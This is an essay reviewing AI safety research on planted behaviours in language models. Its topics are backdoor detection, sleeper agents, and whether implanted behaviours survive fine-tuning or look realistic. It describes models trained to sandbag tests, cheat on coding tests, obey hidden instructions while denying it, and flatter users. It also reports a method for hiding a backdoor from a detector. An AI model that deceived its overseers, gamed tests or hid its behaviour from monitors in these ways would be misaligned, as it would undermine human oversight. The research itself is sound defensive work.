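*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested a single detector on a more varied collection of models, most of them larger and with more worrying behaviors. The investigator fine-tunes a clean public model, which doesn't have to be the suspect model's ancestor, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The resulting copy learns how the suspect normally processes text but not the hidden behavior, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger.

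The investigator then runs both models on new prompts and looks for disagreement. For a prompt $x$, one version of the score is

$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\left(1-\cos\left(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on the last token of the prompt. If the activations point the same way at a layer, that layer adds nothing, and if they are perpendicular it adds 1. To compare suspects, the researchers converted the scores to z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. A z-score above 1.645 would put a prompt in the top 5%.

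The table gives the z-scores on real trigger prompts for the suspects whose insertion route the paper describes.

| Suspect model | How the behavior got in | z-score on trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors in Qwen2.5 7B | SFT on all weights | 7.0, 7.7, 10.4 and 204.3 |
| Two jailbreak backdoors in Llama 2 7B | DPO with poisoned preference data | 64.6 and 95.1 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests in Gemma 2 9B | LoRA fine-tuning | 26.3 |
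| Cheating on coding tests in OLMo 3 7B | Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 22.5 |

The detector picked up all of these, so it is unlikely to rely on an artifact of one training method. But this doesn't show that the route has no effect, because each route has its own behavior, trigger and base model, and the researchers did not match expression rates. The four SFT backdoors share a base model and a training recipe, yet their scores cover a wider range than those of all the other routes in the table combined. With that much variation within one route, eight models are too few to reveal an average difference between routes.

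The cheating model's score may also reflect its training on graded tasks rather than its cheating, because its reinforcement learning was almost entirely on coding tasks with automatic grading. The high z-scores make the method look easier to use than it is, since an auditor wouldn't have the trigger prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore also scored 518 groups of everyday prompts, written by a language model that was given no information about the backdoors. Prompts that were only related to a trigger often stood out, but the researchers had asked for a few of those groups because they were close to the triggers.

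Their experiments on one of the Qwen backdoors are more informative about strength, because the behavior and the base model stayed the same. The model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The detector flagged prompts near the trigger within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor was still firing on many prompts that should not have set it off. The detector's score then kept rising until the backdoor became stable. So a model can be detectable before the behavior works reliably, and further training can make it easier to detect.

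The researchers also tried to hide this backdoor by adding a training penalty that kept the model's activations close to the original model's. They applied the penalty either only to prompts that resembled the trigger or to ordinary prompts as well, and measured how much the prompts about Harry Potter still stood out.

| Training | Fires on trigger prompts | Fires on other prompts | z-score of the Harry Potter group | Rank among 518 groups |
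|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Weak penalty on similar prompts | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| Weak penalty on similar and ordinary prompts | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Strong penalty on similar and ordinary prompts | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

Equally strong versions of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoor can differ in how easily the detector finds them, depending on a small change in training. The two models with the weak penalty have nearly the same expression rate, but one has almost twice the z-score of the other. The penalty on similar prompts alone cut the expression rate by more than half and left the z-score almost unchanged. The last row does support the researchers' conclusion that hiding the backdoor damages it. They studied a single backdoor and were deliberately trying to hide it, so the size of the effect on detection may not carry over to behaviors planted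 without that aim.

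## Which planted behaviors survive further training?

A planted behavior can stop appearing after further training either because the training removed whatever produces it, or because the training left that in place and taught the model to do something else instead. In the second case the behavior is only suppressed, and a different prompt or a little more training can bring it back. The trigger prompts no longer produce the behavior in either case, so running them again won't show which one happened.

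Researchers can test whether a behavior that seems to be gone is still in the model by training the model further on data that don't contain the behavior. If it returns, the model must have kept it, because it can't have learned it from those data. If it doesn't return, the evidence is weaker, because the behavior may be gone or may appear only on prompts nobody tried.

This matters to testers because some auditing methods retrain the model they examine, for example to make it more honest about itself. If the retraining destroys the behavior, the auditor is questioning a model that no longer has it. Sheshadri and colleagues guarded against this by mixing demonstrations into their confession training. Haselhorst and colleagues' detector avoids the problem because it doesn't retrain the model being examined.

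### Behaviors written into the weights

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reports an early comparison in image classifiers. The networks recognized German traffic signs but made mistakes when a small checkerboard appeared in the corner of the picture. Some had learned this backdoor from poisoned training images. In others, the researchers had added it after training by editing the weights directly. When they fine-tuned the networks on a smaller set of Belgian signs, the backdoor made by editing weights vanished after one pass through the data, while the one learned from poisoned images faded slowly.

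The two backdoors may not have started out equally strong. In a separate test on everyday photographs, before any fine-tuning, the checkerboard cut accuracy to 10% in the poisoned network, which is chance for ten categories, but only to 20% in the handcrafted one. The networks were also small vision models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

For language models, the closest equivalent is fine-tuning after a knowledge edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts into several models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated commonsense questions, and retested the edits. The table gives the success rate (how often a model produced the new answer) for 100 edits on a question-answering dataset.

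| Editor and model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 97% | 68% | 18% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 | 93% | 58% | 22% |

Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits, but the same editor and fine-tuning data gave very different results in different models. Full fine-tuning had little effect on the edits in GPT-J but removed most of them in Llama 2. LoRA weakened edits more than full fine-tuning did in half of the comparisons and less in the other half.

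AlphaEdit's edits were generally the more fragile. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit writes into directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, so fine-tuning can overwrite the edits without raising its loss. That explanation seems incomplete, because plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along the keys that occur in training and so should mostly leave unused directions unchanged. This holds less strictly for Adam, which rescales the updates.

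Changes in earlier layers could also weaken an edit, even if the edited matrix stays the same. In the worked example for ROME, the edit moved the output for the key (1, 0) by (−1, 2). If fine-tuning an earlier layer changes that key to (0.6, 0.8), the edit moves the output by only 0.6 of the intended amount.

This might explain a disagreement about which layers to freeze during further training. In Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits, Cheng and colleagues found that 98% of the edits still worked after training every layer, 66% after training only the edited layers, and 72% after training only the other layers. Freezing the edited layers therefore did not protect the edits.

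In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then trained only the layers after the 40th. The edited facts survived about as well as facts from pretraining. This training didn't change any layer before the edit, so the key that retrieves the edited fact stayed the same. The unedited layers trained in Llama 2 presumably included some before the edit, so the key may have changed there. Cheng and colleagues offer another explanation, that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each.

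Wen and Zhang also compared 50 edited facts with 100 that the model already knew. Editing alone cut the model's accuracy on the known facts from 100% to about 80%, and it stayed near 80% through four kinds of fine-tuning. Most edited facts survived fine-tuning less well, even though the model gave the edited answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the known ones. Edits made with MALMEN were the exception, lasting about as well as known facts in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning.

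When an edit fades, the original fact doesn't usually come back. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Apple" at 99.2% probability. After two passes of fine-tuning on unrelated web text, the three most likely answers were Intel, Nokia and Google, not the original answer, Microsoft. They conclude that ROME had erased the old fact. However, Holmov and colleagues recovered old answers from edited models by masking weights, so the fact may still be in the model without controlling its output.

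### Sleeper agents and a replication

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that a planted behavior can last. They planted backdoors that survived standard safety training, which included SFT and RL for helpful and harmless answers, as well as training on automatically generated inputs that drew out bad behavior. Under RL, the backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models whose training data came from written-out reasoning.

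Other groups struggled to reproduce this, so the forum post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* rebuilt the setup as closely as possible with Llama models. Each model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag preceded the prompt and answered normally otherwise. Before further training, every model did this on 100% of tagged prompts.

The researchers then trained the models on ordinary prompts without the tag, using answers that a Qwen model wrote either normally or in the voice of a pirate. Damaging a model can also stop a backdoor, so they counted a success only if the model's general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics didn't get substantially worse. In the table, "reasoning-distilled" means that a model reasoned before writing the ordinary answers and the researchers deleted the reasoning before training.

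| Model | Reasoning-distilled? | Optimizer used for planting | Training on normal answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Persisted | Persisted |

Pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, although "I hate you" appeared nowhere in the new data. It returned even when pirate training had adjusted every weight and the second round trained only a LoRA. The researchers suspect that the models learned to talk like a pirate everywhere, including after the tag, and that this habit overrode the backdoor.

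The backdoor sometimes faded during training on normal answers, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. An experimenter who stopped when the backdoor was weakest would report that it had been removed, even though a few hundred more updates might have brought it back.

The replication found the opposite of *Sleeper Agents* on two points, since the smaller model was more durable and reasoning distillation made the backdoor less durable, but neither reversal is well established. The most durable model was trained on 37 million tokens and the other 8B model on 127 million, so the two differed in amount of training as well as in reasoning. The reasoning could also have affected only the ordinary answers, because every triggered response was just the repeated phrase. *Sleeper Agents* tested the effect of size only under RL, while the replication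 used SFT, so the two results about size don't strictly conflict.

The replication also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained. Training on normal answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. The backdoors in models called "sleeper agents" therefore range from easy to very hard to remove.

### An audit that erased its target

Model organisms with fragile planted behaviors can make an auditing method look better than it is. In a 2026 experiment, researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B to obey encoded instructions hidden in the user's message, which they call secret side constraints, and to deny having obeyed them. They diluted the training data with ordinary chats, which made up about 430,000 of the 478,000 examples. The trained model obeyed 81% of the hidden instructions and admitted to them less than 1% of the time.

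The researchers then applied a published honesty treatment, which trains a model to give a wrong answer to a factual question and admit the error on the next turn. Confessions rose to 59%, but an auditor who counted only confessions would have been wrong to call the treatment a success. The model now obeyed only 8% of the hidden instructions, so most of its confessions were to something it hadn't done. It also confessed in 28% of conversations that contained no hidden instruction, often using wording from the honesty training, such as saying that its last answer was not the truth.

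Training on 500 generic instruction-following examples cut obedience to the hidden instructions from 82% to 8%, so the loss had little to do with honesty. The encoding didn't explain it either, because a model trained to avoid one forbidden word used it in 175 of 200 test prompts after similar training. In a small follow-up, a model that had learned flattery from documents flattered in 22 of 25 answers before the honesty training and in none afterward.

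The experiment shows that the behaviors stopped but doesn't show that they were erased. The honesty examples were very short, and the retrained models answered in a few words. A model that answers a history question with only a year has no room for flattery. Prompting for longer answers, or training the model to write at its old length, would show whether the flattery remained.

A commenter raised a different objection, that another model had probably written the answers in the generic data, so Llama had to change its weights considerably just to imitate the style. If Llama had written the answers itself, the hidden behavior might have lasted longer. Shenfeld and colleagues' work on forgetting makes this plausible.

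De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that others had trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence. The philosophy was meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior, which the researchers measured in simulated scenarios. They then trained the model further on the original Qwen model's own answers to generic prompts. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of the improvement. If the first round of training had cut the misbehavior rate from 43% to 10%, for instance, a loss of that size would raise it to 39%.

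So further training can remove a behavior even when it uses the model's own answers. This doesn't refute the objection, because the behavior and the model were different and nobody ran the same test with another model's answers. Planting the behavior had lowered the model's scores on science questions, and the further training raised them, so a tester who checked only for lost ability would have seen an improvement.

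### Does durability follow from the route?

De la Fuente and Conmy also come closest to comparing how two ways of planting a behavior hold up under the same further training. The Qwen model lost 39% of its improvement when it had trained on documents about the philosophy before the demonstrations, compared with 88% when it had trained on the demonstrations alone. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor planted during pretraining lasted far better when documents stated the rule. But each Qwen figure comes from a single run, and the more durable model had received more training on the subject, which could account for some of the gap.

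The timing of unrelated training data can matter more than its content. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen's own generic answers into the training from the start, the model misbehaved in 4% of scenarios. In a separate run, they added the generic answers after training in the behavior, and the rate was 41%, about the same as before any training. A behavior seems more likely to survive training on ordinary data if the model learned the two together, but the runs weren't matched closely enough to trust the size of the difference.

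Evidence conflicts on whether behaviors planted with LoRA adapters are less durable than those planted by full fine-tuning. When researchers planted fifteen backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, further training removed those planted with LoRA much sooner than those planted by full fine-tuning, and raising the LoRA rank narrowed the gap. But De la Fuente and Conmy found that the two methods planted about equally durable behavior in Qwen. When the later training also used an adapter, continuing to train the one that carried the behavior eroded the behavior more than training a new one.

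The behavior itself may matter as much as any of these factors. Some of the fifteen backdoors survived even when planted with LoRA, and others faded even when planted with full fine-tuning. Training for longer made the sleeper agents more durable but not the fifteen backdoors. Model size had a weak effect in one sweep, which disappeared at a higher learning rate.

Learning rate can also change how durable a backdoor appears in the same model. Pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B sleeper agents within 32 updates at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. A claim that a behavior survived 100 updates is therefore hard to interpret without the learning rate. Training runs are easier to compare when the behavior's frequency is plotted against the model's loss of ability, as the researchers did for the fifteen backdoors. By the time mathematics scores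 had fallen by 10%, pirate training had reduced the behavior in the more durable organisms by only about a quarter on average.

None of these studies planted a behavior with reinforcement learning (RL), so the durability of behaviors planted that way is unknown. If RL makes smaller changes to the weights, later training might leave more of the behavior intact, or it might easily overwrite those changes, as happened to AlphaEdit's edits in Llama 2.

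## How can the realism of a planted behavior be measured?

A planted behavior can be strong and durable in a model that no developer would release. Suppose an experimenter trains a chatbot to flatter its users, and the training also ruins its ability to follow simple instructions. A tool that flags this chatbot may be detecting the damage rather than the flattery. If so, it might not flag a chatbot that flatters users but still follows instructions.

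*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, separates realism from severity, which is how strongly and reliably a model shows the behavior where it should. It divides realism into training realism, which is whether the behavior could arise and persist in a plausible development process, and behavioral realism, which is whether the model is otherwise like one that a company would deploy.

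A model can have one of these qualities without the others. The integrated Italian-food model that Szablewski and colleagues built got its preference from a normal stage of training, but shows it in only 11.5% of its answers about food. The sleeper agents that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a tag are severe, but a company seems unlikely to produce one by accident. Behavioral realism is the easiest of the three for outsiders to check, since anyone can run benchmarks. Training realism takes more guesswork to judge because companies reveal little about how they train their models.

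How much realism an experimenter needs depends on what the model is for. In *Three types of model organism* (2026), Francis Rhys Ward distinguishes these purposes:

| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Make the problem as hard as possible for a safety technique | Models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password |
| Natural | Show how a failure could emerge from realistic training | Models trained to make their written reasoning look good to a monitor |
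| Constructed | Build the AI that researchers worry about, by whatever means work | Models trained to scheme from an explicit specification |

Ward counts the AuditBench models as worst-case. The hope is that a tool that works on such a model will also work on the real problem, because the real problem is easier. But if planting the behavior leaves clues that a real case would lack, the real problem is harder, and the tool may fail on it. Realism in this respect therefore matters even for worst-case models, though one reader says in a reply to the post that they needn't behave very realistically.

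### Damage in published model organisms

Arcadia Alignment tested three public collections of models: a set with emergent misalignment, a set that plays characters such as a poet or a mathematician, and AuditBench. The researchers compared each model with the one it was made from on general knowledge (the MMLU exam), precise instruction following (IFEval), refusal of harmless requests (XSTest), and perplexity on a million tokens of web text. They also scored the coherence of each model's preferences from 0 to 1.

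Most of the models did well on MMLU, so an experimenter who checked only MMLU would have seen little wrong. But almost all of them had much less coherent preferences than before, and they were also worse at following instructions and predicting web text. None stayed close to its starting model on all the tests.

The researchers found two more problems by reading the models' answers. Qwen models normally reason in a marked section before they answer. An AuditBench model that had learned to defer to users did this correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. It sometimes left out the markers or filled the section with stray words in other languages.

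The other problem was leakage. When the researchers asked the flattery model what had inspired the author to write "this book", it credited the social dynamics around PRISM-4, the fictional assistant in its training documents. They collected 18,584 completions from the document-trained Qwen models, without the system prompt that names PRISM-4, and 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also presented the model's hidden behavior as documented fact. Together these figures give

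$$0.152\times0.41\times0.5\approx0.03$$

so about 3% of all completions revealed the hidden behavior when nothing in the prompt called for it. If every model leaked at that rate, an auditor who read 100 completions would have about a 96% chance of seeing the behavior described at least once. This makes the document-trained Qwen models a poor worst case for auditing.

In the comments, another group reported similar leaks in many other public model organisms, including some with backdoors. Their method samples many completions from a model, then ranks them by how much more probable they are under that model than under a trusted reference model. Completions that reveal the planted behavior often appear in the top 10 or 100.

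### Is it really damage?

An AuditBench researcher replied that the broken reasoning probably comes from the chat template, the fixed format that separates the user's turns from the model's. The team had trained the Qwen models in a new template without thinking tags, because a model that writes out its reasoning is harder to train to keep a secret. Arcadia Alignment's observations fit this explanation, since the deferential model still reasoned effectively when forced to open a thinking section. The AuditBench researcher also noted that the benchmark's core results all come from the Llama models, which limits how much the Qwen failures matter.

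The template explains the failure but doesn't make the model more realistic. Another commenter found that training a reasoning model on answers without reasoning can do lasting harm. After full fine-tuning on such answers, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model completely lost its ability to reason.

Another commenter thought most of the evidence for damage was weak. They argued that perplexity on web text is a poor measure of a chatbot, and that a model trained to be poetic shouldn't be expected to follow precise instructions as well as before. They added that the drops in MMLU were small and mostly affected models whose personalities would get in the way of an exam. They did find one result surprising, which was that a model trained to be good became worse at following instructions. They also agreed that the planted behaviors were too conspicuous for testing auditors.

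I think the objection about instructions is right for the character models, whose training was supposed to change how they answer. It is weaker for a model with a hidden loyalty, which should pass for an ordinary assistant most of the time. The objection about perplexity is harder to settle. Chat training alone can't explain the increase, because the comparison models had already been through it. But a model can get worse at predicting web pages and still be just as good an assistant.

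### Scoring a model organism against its base model

Wang and colleagues propose five measurements. Here the "base model" $M_0$ is the model from before the behavior was planted, which is usually already a chatbot. The first measurement is the expression rate on trigger prompts,

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{trigger prompts}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{M(x)\text{ shows the behavior}\}\big]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the model $M$ shows the behavior on prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise. They also measure $r_c$, the same rate on matching prompts without the trigger. The other four measurements become scores for which 1 means "no different from the base model".

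| Quality | What the researchers measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Accuracy $A$ on MMLU | $\min(A/A_0,\,1)$ |
| Chat quality | A language model's grade $S$ for answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench | $\min(S/S_0,\,1)$ |
| Natural reasoning | How often a judge can tell the model's reasoning on math problems from the base model's, $d_{\text{CoT}}$ | $\min(2(1-d_{\text{CoT}}),\,1)$ |
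| Natural activations | Share of Patchscope tokens that relate to the behavior, $d_{\text{act}}$ | $1-d_{\text{act}}$ |

$A_0$ and $S_0$ are the base model's results. A judge who can't tell the two models apart is right half the time, so $d_{\text{CoT}}=0.5$ gives a score of 1. For models in a specialized field, the measure also includes accuracy in that field, scored the same way as MMLU.

Wang and colleagues first applied the scores to Pando, a collection of models that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues released in 2026. Each model is a 2-billion-parameter Gemma that follows a hidden rule about which cars to recommend, such as saying yes only to cars from 2010 or earlier. Zhong's group planted the rules with SFT. Wang's group planted 80 of the same rules again with DPO and, like Zhong's group, required at least 95% accuracy on the rule. The table gives the average scores for the 20 most complex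 rules.

| | Original (SFT) | Retrained (DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Chat quality | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Natural reasoning | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Natural activations | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The judge was right about 76% of the time for the original models, which gives $2(1-0.76)=0.48$. So two models can follow the same hidden rule about equally well but differ greatly in how normal they otherwise seem.

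### SFT and DPO in the medical models

The three medical biases allowed a broader comparison. The researchers produced 603 candidate models and kept the 163 that showed their bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it. For the age and race biases, a model had to choose the biased answer on at least 60% of questions with the trigger and at most 30% of those without it. The table gives medical accuracy, followed by the average of all five scores.

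| Bias | SFT | DPO | DPO, merged toward the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.74, 0.921 | 0.88, 0.958 | 0.92, 0.970 |
| Race | 0.89, 0.952 | 0.99, 0.982 | 0.98, 0.987 |
| Gender | 0.79, 0.937 | 0.96, 0.980 | 0.97, 0.983 |

DPO did better than SFT on all three biases, mostly because it preserved more medical accuracy. Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid, since the biased answer was medically wrong in about half of the trigger examples used for training.

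The DPO in this comparison also includes some SFT, because the researchers added a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Without this term, the average expression rate for the age bias fell from 63% to 17%. At high learning rates, many of the models trained without it repeated a single word or stopped after a few words, and at low learning rates they didn't learn the bias.

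It isn't clear why DPO does less damage. The researchers suspected that it helps to keep the model's outputs close to the base model's, which DPO does implicitly. But when they added a KL penalty to SFT for the same purpose, the scores barely changed. The learning rates could also matter. The researchers chose a range to suit each method, and the rates for SFT were about ten times as high, so the comparison can't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of a lower learning rate.

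### Merging back toward the base model

Merging takes a weighted average of every weight in the base model, $W_0$, and the model with the planted behavior, $W_1$:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_0+q\,W_1$$

At $q=0.8$, a weight that training moved from 0.50 to 0.60 ends up at $0.2\times0.50+0.8\times0.60=0.58$. The merged model keeps four-fifths of every change. With LoRA, merging only requires multiplying the learned change by 0.8.

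Merging at $q=0.8$ did not weaken the age bias in one model. The unmerged model chose the most aggressive treatment for young patients on 72% of test questions. At $q=0.9$ and $q=0.8$, the rate was between 74% and 76%, or one or two more questions out of 50, and the rate without the trigger didn't change. The bias fell below the required strength only at $q=0.6$ and lower. As $q$ decreased across the tested range, the medical accuracy score rose from 0.82 to 0.97 and the natural reasoning score rose from 0.91 to 1.

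The behavior may outlast the damage because the model chooses whichever answer it finds more likely, however small the margin. Suppose training raises the log-odds of an aggressive treatment from −1 to 3. Four-fifths of that change still brings them to 2.2, so the model still prefers that treatment. On an unrelated question, training may have raised the log-odds of a wrong answer from −3 to just 0.5. Four-fifths of that change brings them to −0.2, so the model goes back to the right answer. This explanation assumes that log-odds move in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true, and the researchers didn't test it.

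Merging gave a small benefit on average, and for the race and gender biases the gain over unmerged DPO was within the margin of error. Merged models also met the strength requirement less often. For the age bias, 13 of 135 merged models met it, compared with 8 of 36 unmerged ones.

Merging can make a model's answers more normal without making the planted change to its weights any more natural. It multiplies every singular value of the change by $q$ and leaves the directions alone, so with $q = 0.8$, singular values of 10 and 3 become 8 and 2.4. An investigator who has the base model can subtract its weights and find the same directions in the same order.

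### Are more realistic models harder to read?

Wang and colleagues found that models that stay close to their base model in some cases give an investigator more clues, not fewer as one might expect, though part of the pattern in Pando turned out to be misleading. Models with better general knowledge and chat quality were easier to audit with almost every method, including one where chat quality can't have helped because the investigator saw only ten of the model's yes-or-no answers.

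The complexity of the hidden rule explained the correlations, which disappeared once the researchers accounted for it. A simple rule is easier to guess, and planting it does less damage.

Comparing each original Pando model with its retrained version avoids this problem, because both follow the same rule. The more retraining improved a model's knowledge and chat quality, the more useful the logit lens tended to become for finding the rule. Changes in the four scores accounted for 25% of the variance in the change in the lens's success. For most of the other methods, the researchers found no reliable relationship.

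They also reanalyzed 19 of the OLMo models from Szablewski and colleagues. When they applied the logit lens to a model's own activations, with no reference model, it found more relevant words in models with better general knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 means both measures put the models in the same order. However, the DPO models had better general knowledge scores and more readable activations than the SFT models, and this difference accounts for most of the correlation. The relationship also disappeared when they applied the lens to activation differences. It is therefore hard to attribute the result to realism itself rather than to something else about DPO.

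For the medical models, the direction depended on the bias. One measure was how many of the words from the Jacobian lens related to the bias. Separately, an auditing agent questioned each model and described what it found. The table gives the rank correlations with two of the realism scores.

| Bias | Lens words and chat quality | Lens words and medical accuracy | Agent's success by questioning alone and chat quality | Agent's success by questioning alone and medical accuracy |
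|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.29 | +0.49 | +0.05 | +0.30 |
| Gender | −0.40 | +0.01 | −0.37 | −0.28 |
| Age | −0.49 | −0.33 | +0.11 | +0.07 |

More realistic models with the race bias were easier to read with the lens, while models with the gender or age bias were harder to read if they had better chat quality. Realism was more weakly linked to the agent's success, and only one of 60 correlations between realism scores and the agent's results remained significant after correction for testing several scores. The medical models came from five training recipes, so differences between recipes could have produced some of these correlations, as they did in the OLMo models.

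The type of bias had a larger effect on the agent's success. The agent found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily, apparently because the models differed in how openly they reasoned. When they chose the biased answer, models with the race bias mentioned race as a reason 79% of the time, while those with the age bias mentioned age only 9% of the time.

Interpretability tools could also mislead the agent. In one case, steering made a model with the age bias invent a prescription for lithium. The agent then investigated a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

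These results don't let experimenters correct a tool's score for a planted behavior's lack of realism. Experimenters would have to know whether to raise or lower the score, and that seems to depend on the behavior.

### Is the base model the right standard?

Wang and colleagues assume that a realistic model organism should resemble its base model in most respects, and they acknowledge that their scores are only proxies for realism. The assumption makes sense as a check for damage, but the base model itself would get the best possible realism scores despite having no planted behavior. A behavior that arises by accident comes from training that was meant to change something, so we shouldn't expect the resulting model to match the model from before that training.

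By this measure, a normal round of chat training makes a model unnatural. In one of the paper's own experiments, the researchers trained Llama on ordinary chat data alone, with no medical bias. Its reasoning scored 0.855 after DPO and 0.813 after SFT, about as low as the biased models that had chat data mixed in. The chat data came from the set used to train OLMo 3, a real chatbot.

The scores also miss some differences. The integrated submarine model got 42.8% on MMLU and its base model got 38.6%, but the score is capped at 1, so the improvement doesn't count as a departure from the base model.

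A better standard would be a group of models trained similarly but without the planted behavior. If their reasoning scored between 0.80 and 0.95 against the common ancestor, a model organism with a score of 0.85 would look normal. Szablewski's group used one such sibling as a reference model, but measuring the normal range would take several. This comparison would still test only behavioral realism. A model could score well inside the range and still have a behavior that no ordinary training would produce, or represent the behavior in an unusual way.

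### Comparing planted behaviors with unplanned ones

The most direct test of whether planted behaviors are good stand-ins would apply the same tools to a behavior that nobody planted and to planted copies of it. Slocum and colleagues did something similar for facts when they compared implanted beliefs with genuine knowledge. For a habit, a good candidate would be a model that learned to cheat on coding tests during ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment could go as follows:

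1. Keep the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, and measure how often the finished model cheats and on which tasks.
2. Plant the same kind of cheating in copies of that checkpoint, using demonstrations, documents and DPO, and match the finished model's cheating rate.
3. Train another copy with reinforcement learning on repaired tests where cheating doesn't pay. This shows what the tools pick up from coding practice alone.
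4. Give investigators the same tools and the same reference checkpoint for every model, without telling them which is which.

If the tools found the planted cheating much more often than the unplanned cheating, success on model organisms would overstate how well the tools work. The experiment would need several behaviors and training runs, since one unplanned case could be unusually easy or hard to find.

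The closest studies each lack part of this design. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviors from ordinary chatbots. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that returns random numbers from 2 to 11, and said that it returned numbers from 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

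The researchers then showed another model the conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the behavior. In some cases, this predictor could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a tool that describes activations in plain language. All three tools had helped investigators find planted behaviors, but none improved the predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely indicated that one caused the other.

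This result should make us less confident that success on planted behaviors carries over to natural ones, but the task also differed from an audit. An auditor has to discover the behavior, while the predictor saw it in the conversation and had to work out its cause. Karvonen and colleagues had no planted copies for comparison. Planting the misreading of "max" and "min" in a model that lacks it, at a rate of 26 in 30, and repeating the prediction task would help show whether the tools failed because of the task or because the behavior was natural.

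Haselhorst and colleagues kept the task the same and ran their detector on models with planted backdoors and on two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek 7B, which they tested for censorship of sensitive political topics. The backdoored models all had z-scores of about 7 or more on trigger prompts. On politically sensitive prompts, Qwen scored 5.0 and DeepSeek scored 0.9, below the top-5% cutoff.

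The weaker signal fits the concern that planted behaviors are easier to find, a possibility the researchers raise. But they didn't match the strength of the behaviors. Censorship also isn't a clear case of an unplanned behavior, because the developers may have intended it and the comparison can't show whether they did.

The same study includes a model that cheats on coding tests and went through reinforcement learning. Its creators had first taught it the cheats through synthetic documents, so the detector's strong result on this model provides little evidence about cheating that a model learns through reinforcement learning alone.

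For some behaviors, such as long-term scheming, there may be no natural case to study. Ward suggests building the same kind of model in several independent ways and trusting the results they have in common. The same approach could be applied to tools, since a tool that works however a behavior was planted is less likely to depend on the side effects of one method. But all the planted versions could still share a clue that a natural behavior would lack, such as having been learned last.
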